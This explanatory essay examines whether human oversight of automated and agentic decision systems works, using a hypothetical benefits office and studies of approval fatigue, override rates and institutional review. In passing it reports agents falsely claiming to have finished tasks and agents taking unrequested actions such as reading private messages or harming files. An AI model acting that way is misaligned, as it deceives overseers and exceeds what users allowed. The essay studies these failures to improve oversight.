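People can make a sincere effort to check an AI's work and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, a caseworker who spends ten minutes rereading the tax record can miss a mistake in the payslip, even though the log of the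 review looks impressive.

**Override rates.** An override rate near zero is a warning sign if the software is known to make mistakes. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without the system's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the security of AI-written software, compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate.

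That comparison helps but isn't enough, because a 3.4% override rate could also come from a team that corrects 300 errors and introduces only 40. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues more generally that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests looking at the quality of overrides, near misses, and whether reviewers could actually change outcomes.

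An override target would be worse than no target. If a manager set a target of 5%, to match the software's error rate, caseworkers could meet it by changing 500 of 10,000 recommendations at random. On average, they would correct 25 errors and introduce 475, raising the total from 500 to 950.

The benefits office could reasonably combine planted errors to estimate the catch rate, a second reading of overrides to count the false ones, and a small blind review to look for unexpected kinds of error. Timing logs could run in the background to show where to look. The office most needs to compare the system's performance with and without oversight, which Langer and colleagues include among their proposed measures in the report on the Dagstuhl seminar. None of the single figures provides that comparison.

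### Retesting, and acting on a bad result

Langer and colleagues leave open how often an organisation should repeat its tests, but mention system updates and staff changes as possible reasons to repeat them. Even an update that improves the software can call for a new test. Suppose a new version halves the software's errors to 250 a month, while the caseworkers still catch 30% of them and wrongly change 2% of correct recommendations. The caseworkers now correct 75 errors and introduce 195, so their review raises the total from 250 to 370. To offset the errors they introduce, they would need to catch 78% of the software's errors, up from 38% before the update.

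The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports experiments in which people checked matches made by commercial face recognition software. They caught many false matches, but stricter settings, which reduced the software's errors, made the remaining ones harder to detect. How well people caught false matches also varied between algorithms that were about equally accurate. A good result with one version of the benefits software is therefore weak evidence that reviewers will catch errors in the next version.

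People's habits change too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier habits. The office might test before launch, after three months, and then once a year, with an extra test after any significant update, a large change in caseload or the loss of an experienced caseworker. Those intervals are a guess, and the office should shorten them if results vary a lot.

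If the result is bad, the office could keep review but have a second caseworker check each override before it takes effect. If those checks were always right, they would remove the 190 new mistakes and keep the 150 corrections, cutting the total to 350 mistakes. But caseworkers may stop disagreeing if only their disagreements are checked, so the second caseworker should also check some agreements.

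The stopping rule is for results that such repairs can't fix. The ICO suggests having a fallback, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long it can be used while developers repair the system. The benefits office would struggle to process every claim manually. At 21 minutes each, 10,000 claims take 3,500 hours a month, the work of 25 caseworkers, and the office has three. Handling only the 2,000 recommended refusals manually would take 700 hours, or five caseworkers. The office could make this its stopping rule if it arranged in advance to borrow two people.

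## What changes when AI agents act on their own?

Planted errors can test the caseworkers because the benefits software makes one recommendation per claim for them to accept or reject. Suppose the office replaces this software with an AI agent, a system that can use tools to act. The agent looks up a claimant's tax and payroll data, writes to the claimant for missing documents, reads the replies, and drafts a refusal if the evidence is insufficient. A caseworker must still approve each refusal.

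The written safeguard is the same, but much of what decides the claim now happens before the caseworker sees it. The agent might send a request for a payslip to an old address, wait ten days, record that the claimant did not reply, and draft a refusal for lack of evidence. Each step follows the office's procedure. The caseworker then sees a file with no payslip and a draft refusal that seems correct.

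Other harms appear only across many cases. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Over a week, though, the declined requests come disproportionately from students seeking supervision, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to that pattern but could not see it in any single decision.

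The office has far too little time for a person to approve every step. If the agent takes 30 steps per claim, 10,000 claims a month produce 300,000 steps. The three caseworkers have 420 hours between them, or about five seconds per step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that an agent can't be left to work unattended if a person must review every action. Approving only a plan takes less time, but according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, such as a wrong address.

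### How often people approve an agent's requests

Most of the data comes from software development, where people adopted agents early. A coding agent typically asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic gave no sample size for either figure.

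High approval rates don't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. Users also push back on some kinds of questions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of permission requests.

Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would have run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

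The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support a product change. People who click quickly may also reach 50 requests sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands suggests that step-by-step approval is a weak safeguard.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections.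 Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures may be worse. The researchers warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may be approving requests out of fatigue or to meet a deadline.

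Some approval requests also give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. A caseworker would face the same difficulty with a request that read only "Send letter 14B".

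### What developers did in response

Several developers have replaced most human approvals with an automated check. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use of its coding agent. Under manual approval, 720 would have interrupted the user. The automated check approved 713 of those and refused seven, and only three ended with a question to the user. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak), from the coding company Cursor, reports that users are now interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

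OpenAI warns that its check is no guarantee of security, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A similar check might help the benefits office, but a refusal that one program drafts and another approves would still be solely automated. The incentives also differ, because a developer who approves a bad command often damages their own project, while a caseworker who approves a bad refusal harms somebody else.

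### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which people would exercise control mainly before and after an agent's run, and step in during it at points they had chosen beforehand. They draw on older research about supervising automation, in which the supervisor's role shifts towards planning and learning because continuous monitoring becomes impractical. They also compare the agent with a human subordinate, who picks up unwritten expectations through training and conversation. An agent may not pick these up, so the person delegating the work has to write them down.

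The written limits have four parts. For the benefits office, they might include:

- **Purposes.** The agent should establish what the claimant is entitled to, so it must also look for evidence in the claimant's favour.
- **Boundaries.** It may read tax records for the period of the claim but may not contact the claimant's landlord.
- **Considerations for unclear cases.** A missing reply is not evidence of dishonesty.
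- **Triggers for handing over.** A person takes the case if a letter comes back undelivered or the claimant mentions eviction.

The agent then works alone unless a trigger applies. Afterwards, the person inspects complete runs and revises the limits. In the research group example, the leader may realise that she gives students priority only when she sees the declined meetings, and she can then write that down.

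Baum and colleagues set three conditions and match them to the abilities that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. First, people must be able to express the limits as reasons that allow exceptions, which helps them interpret the system's output. Second, they must be able to compare what the agent did with those limits, which corresponds to monitoring. Third, revisions must reach the agent reliably and in time. The researchers link this last condition, together with the triggers, to the abilities to override and stop a system.

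The last match is the weakest because revising the limits improves later cases, while Article 14 also requires that a person be able to reverse the output in the current case. The office would still need an override and a stop function that work even when no trigger has applied.

Baum and colleagues generally expect the deployer to write the limits, as part of its duties under Article 26, and the provider to build a system that can follow them. They leave open whether writing the limits could count as a "substantial modification", which would make the deployer a provider under Article 25. The benefits office would want legal advice on this before starting, since it could take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

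**Who answers for harm.** In this account, the person who delegates the work must answer for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did everything properly and could not have foreseen it. Answering means giving affected people an explanation and a justification. The person is to blame only if they have neither a justification nor a good excuse, for example because they wrote careless limits or skipped inspections. If the agent fails to follow reasonable limits, the provider must answer. One party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. The account doesn't settle who must pay compensation.

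Baum and colleagues analyze only a single person supervising one or more agents, and say their analysis needs further work to cover institutions. This is a serious gap for a benefits office, where one manager may set the agent's limits while another sets the caseload. The office should make one official responsible for those limits and give that person authority to suspend the agent. Otherwise the office may create another "liability sponge".

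### Cases nobody foresaw

Baum and colleagues accept the objection that nobody can write limits for every case. They ask people to write down the limits they can, mark unsettled questions, and revise the limits as inspections reveal gaps. In the meantime, unfamiliar cases should go to a person, and if harm still occurs, someone owes the affected person an answer.

This reply is reasonable for a system that improves over time, but it is less help to the first claimant who falls into a gap. It also depends partly on the agent recognising an unfamiliar case, and the EDPS lists that among the assumptions organisations get wrong.

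People may also struggle to set firm limits for cases they could foresee. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. A second saw only the actions that an automated check passed on. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

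The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked unrequested actions without blocking any requested ones, but only ten of 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

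The participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation with no real consequences, and the four categories were broad. A trained official with narrower rules might do much better. Still, if the benefits office writes "ask a caseworker" beside most actions, it will postpone the decisions until its caseworkers are busiest.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written limits and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They say an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent that can't meet their three conditions, and they doubt that current agents meet them.

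### Which actions should wait for a person?

The assessment needs to list every kind of action the agent can take and how a person will review each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends basing the review on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. The share would probably be higher in a benefits office, where much of the work is writing to people.

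| Action | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up permitted tax and payroll records | Sample | The office can correct a mistake before deciding |
| Sending a standard acknowledgement or reminder | Sample | A mistake usually does little harm |
| Recommending payment | Sample, plus all doubtful cases | The office can often recover an overpayment, though repaying it may hurt the claimant |
| Asking an employer for information | Wait for a person | The request reveals that someone has claimed a benefit |
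| Writing to a claimant about suspected fraud | Wait for a person | The accusation causes distress and may be wrong |
| Recording that a claimant failed to reply | Wait for a person | This can lead directly to a refusal |
| Sending a refusal or stopping a payment | Wait for a person | The claimant may lose income |

The caseworker who approves a refusal should see both the draft and how the agent gathered the evidence. If the claim failed because of a missing document, the screen should show when the agent asked for it, what address it wrote to, and whether the letter arrived.

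For the other actions, the office should sample whole cases. An inspector who follows 200 claims from start to finish can see that the agent keeps asking the same people for documents they have already sent, even if each letter looks fine when checked separately. If a fault affects 1% of claims, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one affected claim, but the chance falls to 18% if the fault affects one claim in 1,000. The office therefore also needs triggers for known warning signs, such as returned letters and repeated requests for one document.

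At 30 minutes each, 200 inspections take 100 hours a month. That leaves the caseworkers 320 hours for the 2,000 refusals, or just under ten minutes each, before they deal with any other approvals. The agent may save time gathering evidence, but the office will have to spend some of that time on review.

The Singapore Consensus allows organisations to relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. The office should judge reliability by measuring errors rather than counting approvals, because a caseworker who approved 500 letters in a row may have stopped reading them.

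The office also has to change its planted errors to include faults in the steps that produce a file, because a wrong recommendation attached to a complete file would not test whether caseworkers notice those faults. For example, the assessor could plant a refusal that depends on a letter sent to an old address, then record whether the caseworker notices, what they do about it, and how long the correction takes.

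### What the contact person needs

Suppose a refused claimant phones and says that no letter ever came. The contact person can't settle this from the final draft and the name of the caseworker who approved it. They need:

- every step in order, with its time and the version of the limits then in force;
- the documents the agent used, as they stood at that time;
- copies of all messages, with delivery records from the mail system;
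- each human approval, including what the caseworker saw on screen;
- any steps that an automated check refused, and what the agent did next;
- any later actions that relied on the mistake, such as a notice to another department.

The agent's own account of its work is not enough for oversight. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks when the system's records showed they had not. If the agent reports in its summary that it contacted the claimant, the contact person should still check the delivery record.

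The record also has to be short enough to use during a phone call. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done, but 42.1% sometimes didn't read its reasoning thoroughly because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. A one-page timeline with links to the original documents would suit the contact person better than thousands of lines of logs.

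*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that accountability requires more than logging. The contact person must also be able to suspend the agent's work on the claim. Otherwise, the agent may send another demand while the complaint is open. If the letter did go to an old address, the office should withdraw the refusal, correct the address, give the claimant a new deadline, and search for other refusals that followed an undelivered letter.

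## Should risk frameworks rely on human oversight at all?

Planted errors, contact persons and delivery records are ways to make human oversight work better, but Green questions whether policymakers should depend on it at all. Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgment at the moment when software produces a particular recommendation. The term therefore covers a caseworker who approves a refusal but not an analyst who compares several months of refusals.

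### Why Green thinks the requirement does harm

The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments want to use algorithms that make mistakes, reproduce biases or ignore people's circumstances.
2. Policymakers respond to these worries by requiring a person to oversee each decision.
3. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The requirement therefore leaves the faults in place while making the system look safe enough to adopt.
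5. When the system causes harm, the blame falls on the front-line employee who approved the decision, although managers and vendors chose and designed the system.

The evidence about people's ability to oversee software is strong, but it is mixed because Allegheny County's call workers were less likely to follow scores that were wrong. Green accepts that better design may help, and says how much is an open question. But agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

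The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on COMPAS is the clearest example of this false reassurance. The court worried that the scores might be wrong or biased, but it still let judges see them, along with a list of warnings. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court needed to decide whether it was good enough. Relying on judges' discretion let the court approve the tool without deciding that question.

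Green concludes that officials who would trust a tool only if staff overrode it often should improve the tool or stop using it.

Even perfect reviewers would not answer every objection. Many critics of police face recognition object to the surveillance itself. If officers caught every false match, the surveillance would become more effective, and critics would find it harder to argue that the police shouldn't have the software. Green's paper is about governments, but the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* quotes an op-ed in which Green and a co-author give companies the same warning.

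### Moral crumple zones

Green's main example of misplaced blame is the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after face recognition software wrongly matched him. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the people who used it. The chief called the investigation "sloppy", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline, even though the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the police leadership and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use.

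In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish this from a "liability sponge". Both absorb blame, but a moral crumple zone does so to shield somebody else, such as the designer or the manager who bought the system.

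At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and the operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored problems with a clogged pipe for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline nonetheless blamed "human error".

Elish's discussion of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, is more useful to an assessor. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers how well the pilot and the autopilot work together. An autopilot that gives the required time has met its standard even if the handover goes wrong, so under those rules only the pilot can have failed.

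The benefits office could create the same problem through its contract with the provider. Suppose the contract allows the software to be wrong in 5% of cases and makes caseworkers responsible for catching the errors. If 5% of the recommendations in a year were wrong, the software would still count as performing normally, and every wrong refusal that got through would count as a caseworker's mistake.

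Elish doesn't claim that operators are always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed a computer error. The harm had emerged slowly, after months of inquiries, and the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Wrong refusals of benefits also tend to emerge slowly, so there may be more time to examine the software than after a plane crash. But if one refusal leads to an eviction that makes the news, the caseworker named on the file may be blamed.

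The paper is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and it draws on too few accidents to establish how common the pattern is. Operators can also be partly at fault. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its software had misclassified her and Uber had disabled the car's standard safety features, but there were also concerns that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that UK and EU legal frameworks should assign responsibility without making that person a scapegoat.

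### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue that developers, commentators and regulators use the phrase "human in the loop" to imply safety without describing what the person does. They compare this with greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are.

They also think the loop metaphor is wrong. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can join that loop. A benefits decision has no such loop, because the data come from employers and tax records and the refusal goes to the claimant. A loop does exist when people's feedback trains a model, but its purpose is to improve the model, not to oversee decisions.

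The law can reward vague claims of human oversight. The European Union's since-withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive excluded systems in which a human played a role. According to *Humanwashing*, this gave companies a reason to mention a human without saying more. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling makes a similar point about US administrative law, where terms like "human in the loop" can help people keep up with new technology but sometimes mislead them.

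Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have on decisions, and whether any work demonstrates it. They say that if there is no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. These are good questions for an assessor, but the label goes too far if it implies an intention to mislead. Many of the employers the ICO spoke to seem to have sincerely believed that their managers made the decisions. An office that has never measured its caseworkers' accuracy has no evidence that they help, but they may still do so.

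### Green's alternative: institutional oversight

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the employee to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to publish a written justification and get it approved.

The justification begins with "red lines", which are uses that no safeguard could make acceptable. Green would include police face recognition among them. For any other use, the agency considers how much the decision depends on human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if rigorous tests have found it accurate and fair, and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. The table gives Green's four combinations of discretion and trustworthiness, with examples from the benefits office.

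| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with software where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Example: an untested tool that adds up declared income* | Only people. *Example: an untested tool that guesses whether a claimant is honest* |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only software. *Example: a well-tested payment calculator* | Mainly or only people, with software where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Example: a well-tested tool that flags doubtful hardship claims* |

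If people will work with the software, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the people who would do the job. After adoption, the agency keeps monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the software more often for one racial group.

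The public, or a body answerable to it, then decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology's uses and effects, discuss the report at a public meeting, and get the city council's approval before using the technology. State and federal agencies could adapt the "notice and comment" procedure they use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments, and explain how the final version responds to them.

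In the two-minute version of the example, the benefits office would fail at the first stage because it has no evidence that its caseworkers improve the software's decisions. If the office used the software anyway, Green would hold its leaders mainly responsible for the resulting errors. Caseworkers would still be responsible for real carelessness, but not for failing at a task that nobody had shown they could do.

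### The case for keeping people

Institutional review can show that the benefits software is right 95% of the time, but not which claimants are in the other 5%. A council that approves the software in January won't see the letter a claimant sends in June to explain an unusual payment, so if the software can't read the letter, a person has to. Crootof and colleagues also describe a resilience role, in which a person takes over when the system breaks down.

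People may also be owed a hearing. According to Crootof and colleagues, a legal system is legitimate partly because people can tell their own story, which requires them to know the competing account and be able to answer it. Even a careful approval of the software by a city council doesn't give a refused claimant that account or a chance to answer it. The claimant needs someone who can give reasons, listen to a reply and act on it.

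However, a hearing is worth defending only if it can change the result. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. A human could therefore make a decision seem more legitimate even if the reasons they gave were inaccurate. That would help the office avoid complaints without helping claimants, which is close to what Wilson and colleagues mean by humanwashing.

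Supporters can also reply that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can become symbolic and turn overseers into scapegoats, but treat these as problems to solve by defining roles, providing resources and measuring results. Other industries offer precedents. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry began to treat accidents as failures of people and machines working together. US railroad regulators have written detailed requirements based on research into how people use control systems. Crootof and colleagues recommend similar rules for AI, but warn that such rules can be costly and won't always be worth it.

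The same design work would have to cover pressures from outside the office. Many US states require doctors to consult a risk score before they prescribe controlled drugs. The company behind the score says the score doesn't replace the doctor's judgment. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, so better training alone would probably not lead doctors to override the score often.

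Finally, if nobody reviews individual decisions, nobody may be accountable for them. The provider can say that the office chose the settings, while the office can say that the software followed them. A caseworker with real control over the decision could answer for it. Green would instead hold the agency's leaders responsible. That addresses the policy, but it is less useful to a claimant who wants to know why one payslip was ignored, because the leaders would still need to appoint someone who can find out.

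### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is over what counts as human oversight. Gaube and colleagues count the analyst who studies months of refusals and the compliance officer who can demand changes as human overseers, while Green would call much of that work institutional. Both sides want organisations to test whether oversight works. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also takes a middle position. It calls human oversight a necessary safeguard but argues that the AI Act's version depends on problematic assumptions about human judgment and institutional responsibility.

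Good oversight may be possible but cost more than an organisation will pay. Suppose a benefits office reviews 2,000 refusals a month that an AI system has recommended, of which 100 are wrong, and a caseworker's time costs €40 an hour. Suppose also that two-minute reviews would correct ten of the mistakes and full reviews of 21 minutes would correct 60. The short reviews would cost about €2,700 a month and the full reviews €28,000, so each of the 50 extra corrections would cost about €507, before counting any mistakes the caseworkers add.

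That could be money well spent if each mistake costs a family several months' rent, but the office may have bought the software to save that money. Supporters of human oversight tend to have the full reviews in mind, while critics point out that organisations usually pay for the two-minute ones. The two sides could agree about what each kind of review achieves and still disagree about whether a law should rely on them.

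The cost may also rise over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by practicing work that AI now does. Caseworkers who learned the job before the software arrived may perform well in a test this year, but their successors may never have decided a difficult claim without it. To give them practice, the office would have to set aside some claims for people to decide without the software, which would further reduce the expected savings.

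**Burden of proof.** Green would presume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency proves that it does. The AI Act requires competent overseers, but doesn't require the agency to show beforehand that they catch enough errors. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. For example, if a test is too small to show whether review reduces errors, Green's rule would stop the agency from adopting the software, while the Act would probably let it proceed.

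Green's position is more persuasive on who should gather the evidence, since the office has the files and the claimants don't. But if the existing process is worse, a high standard of proof delays an improvement. Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a month, and caseworkers get 700 wrong on their own but 540 wrong with the software. Each month spent gathering proof then means 160 more mistakes. A fair test would compare the proposed arrangement with the one it replaces, including its errors. The office could get some of that evidence by running the software for a few months without letting it affect any claim, and comparing its recommendations with the caseworkers' decisions.

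Some benefits of oversight are also hard to prove. The office can count wrong refusals, but Crootof and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily verify whether a person has protected dignity or fairness, because people define these differently. Frameworks that strictly require numbers could therefore favour error-catching over hearings because errors are easier to count.

**What to do with a failing system.** Green would ban some uses and require agencies to improve or abandon other tools that need constant correction. Crootof and colleagues take no general position for or against automation. They recommend deciding what purpose the human should serve, then considering whether audits, performance standards, published reasons or a right to contest would serve it better. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen where meaningful oversight isn't achievable.

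The right response depends on the failure. If the software misreads one payroll code, the provider should fix it, and caseworkers can check the affected claims in the meantime. If it ignores letters from claimants, the office should change the software or send those claims to people. If it can't tell honest claimants from dishonest ones, more reviewers won't help much, so the office should stop using it. The objection to a system that tracks everyone's movements has little to do with accuracy, so only a ban would answer it.

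### Could public approval become a formality too?

Green's proposal depends on officials and the public examining an agency's justification carefully. But councillors can also have too much to read, too little expertise and pressure to agree. The agency would write the report, perhaps with figures from the provider, and might already have spent money on the project and promised savings before the council saw the report. Green acknowledges that robust public participation is still an "open challenge". He offers the Cambridge ordinance as a model but doesn't report how often the council has refused a request.

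A council's approval rate would be as hard to interpret as a caseworker's override rate. If the council approved all 30 systems proposed in a year, agencies might have withdrawn the bad ones beforehand, or the councillors might not have read the reports.

Authorities can also ignore public participation. Detroit's police adopted face recognition despite considerable opposition. Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations called for red lines around uses such as predictive policing. The proposal allowed most of the uses they had listed and labelled them high-risk. The US cities that banned police face recognition did so after determined local campaigns. People who claim benefits are less likely to have the time and organisation for such a campaign, and few may hear about a consultation on income-matching software.

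Still, the workloads differ. The benefits software makes 120,000 recommendations a year. If a review panel spent 40 hours deciding whether to adopt it, that would equal 1.2 seconds per recommendation, the same as the reported average for Cigna's doctors. But the panel could spend all 40 hours on questions that affect every claim, such as the software's error rate and the caseworkers' caseload. It would also work in public, where a welfare adviser could challenge the figures. However, a careless approval would affect all 120,000 recommendations.

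Democratic theorists have long favored designing institutions on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Doing so here would mean having several people decide, publishing their reasons, letting affected people challenge the approval, and changing the outside auditors every few years so that they don't come to depend on the agency. New auditors would know less about the software, so the office might replace only some of them at a time.

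The council could also make its approval expire after a year. To renew it, the benefits office would have to submit its caseworkers' latest catch rate and false override rate, the number of complaints it had upheld, and an independent check of uncontested refusals. If the office missed the deadline, it would have to stop using the software, so the system could not keep running just because councillors were too busy to read the report.
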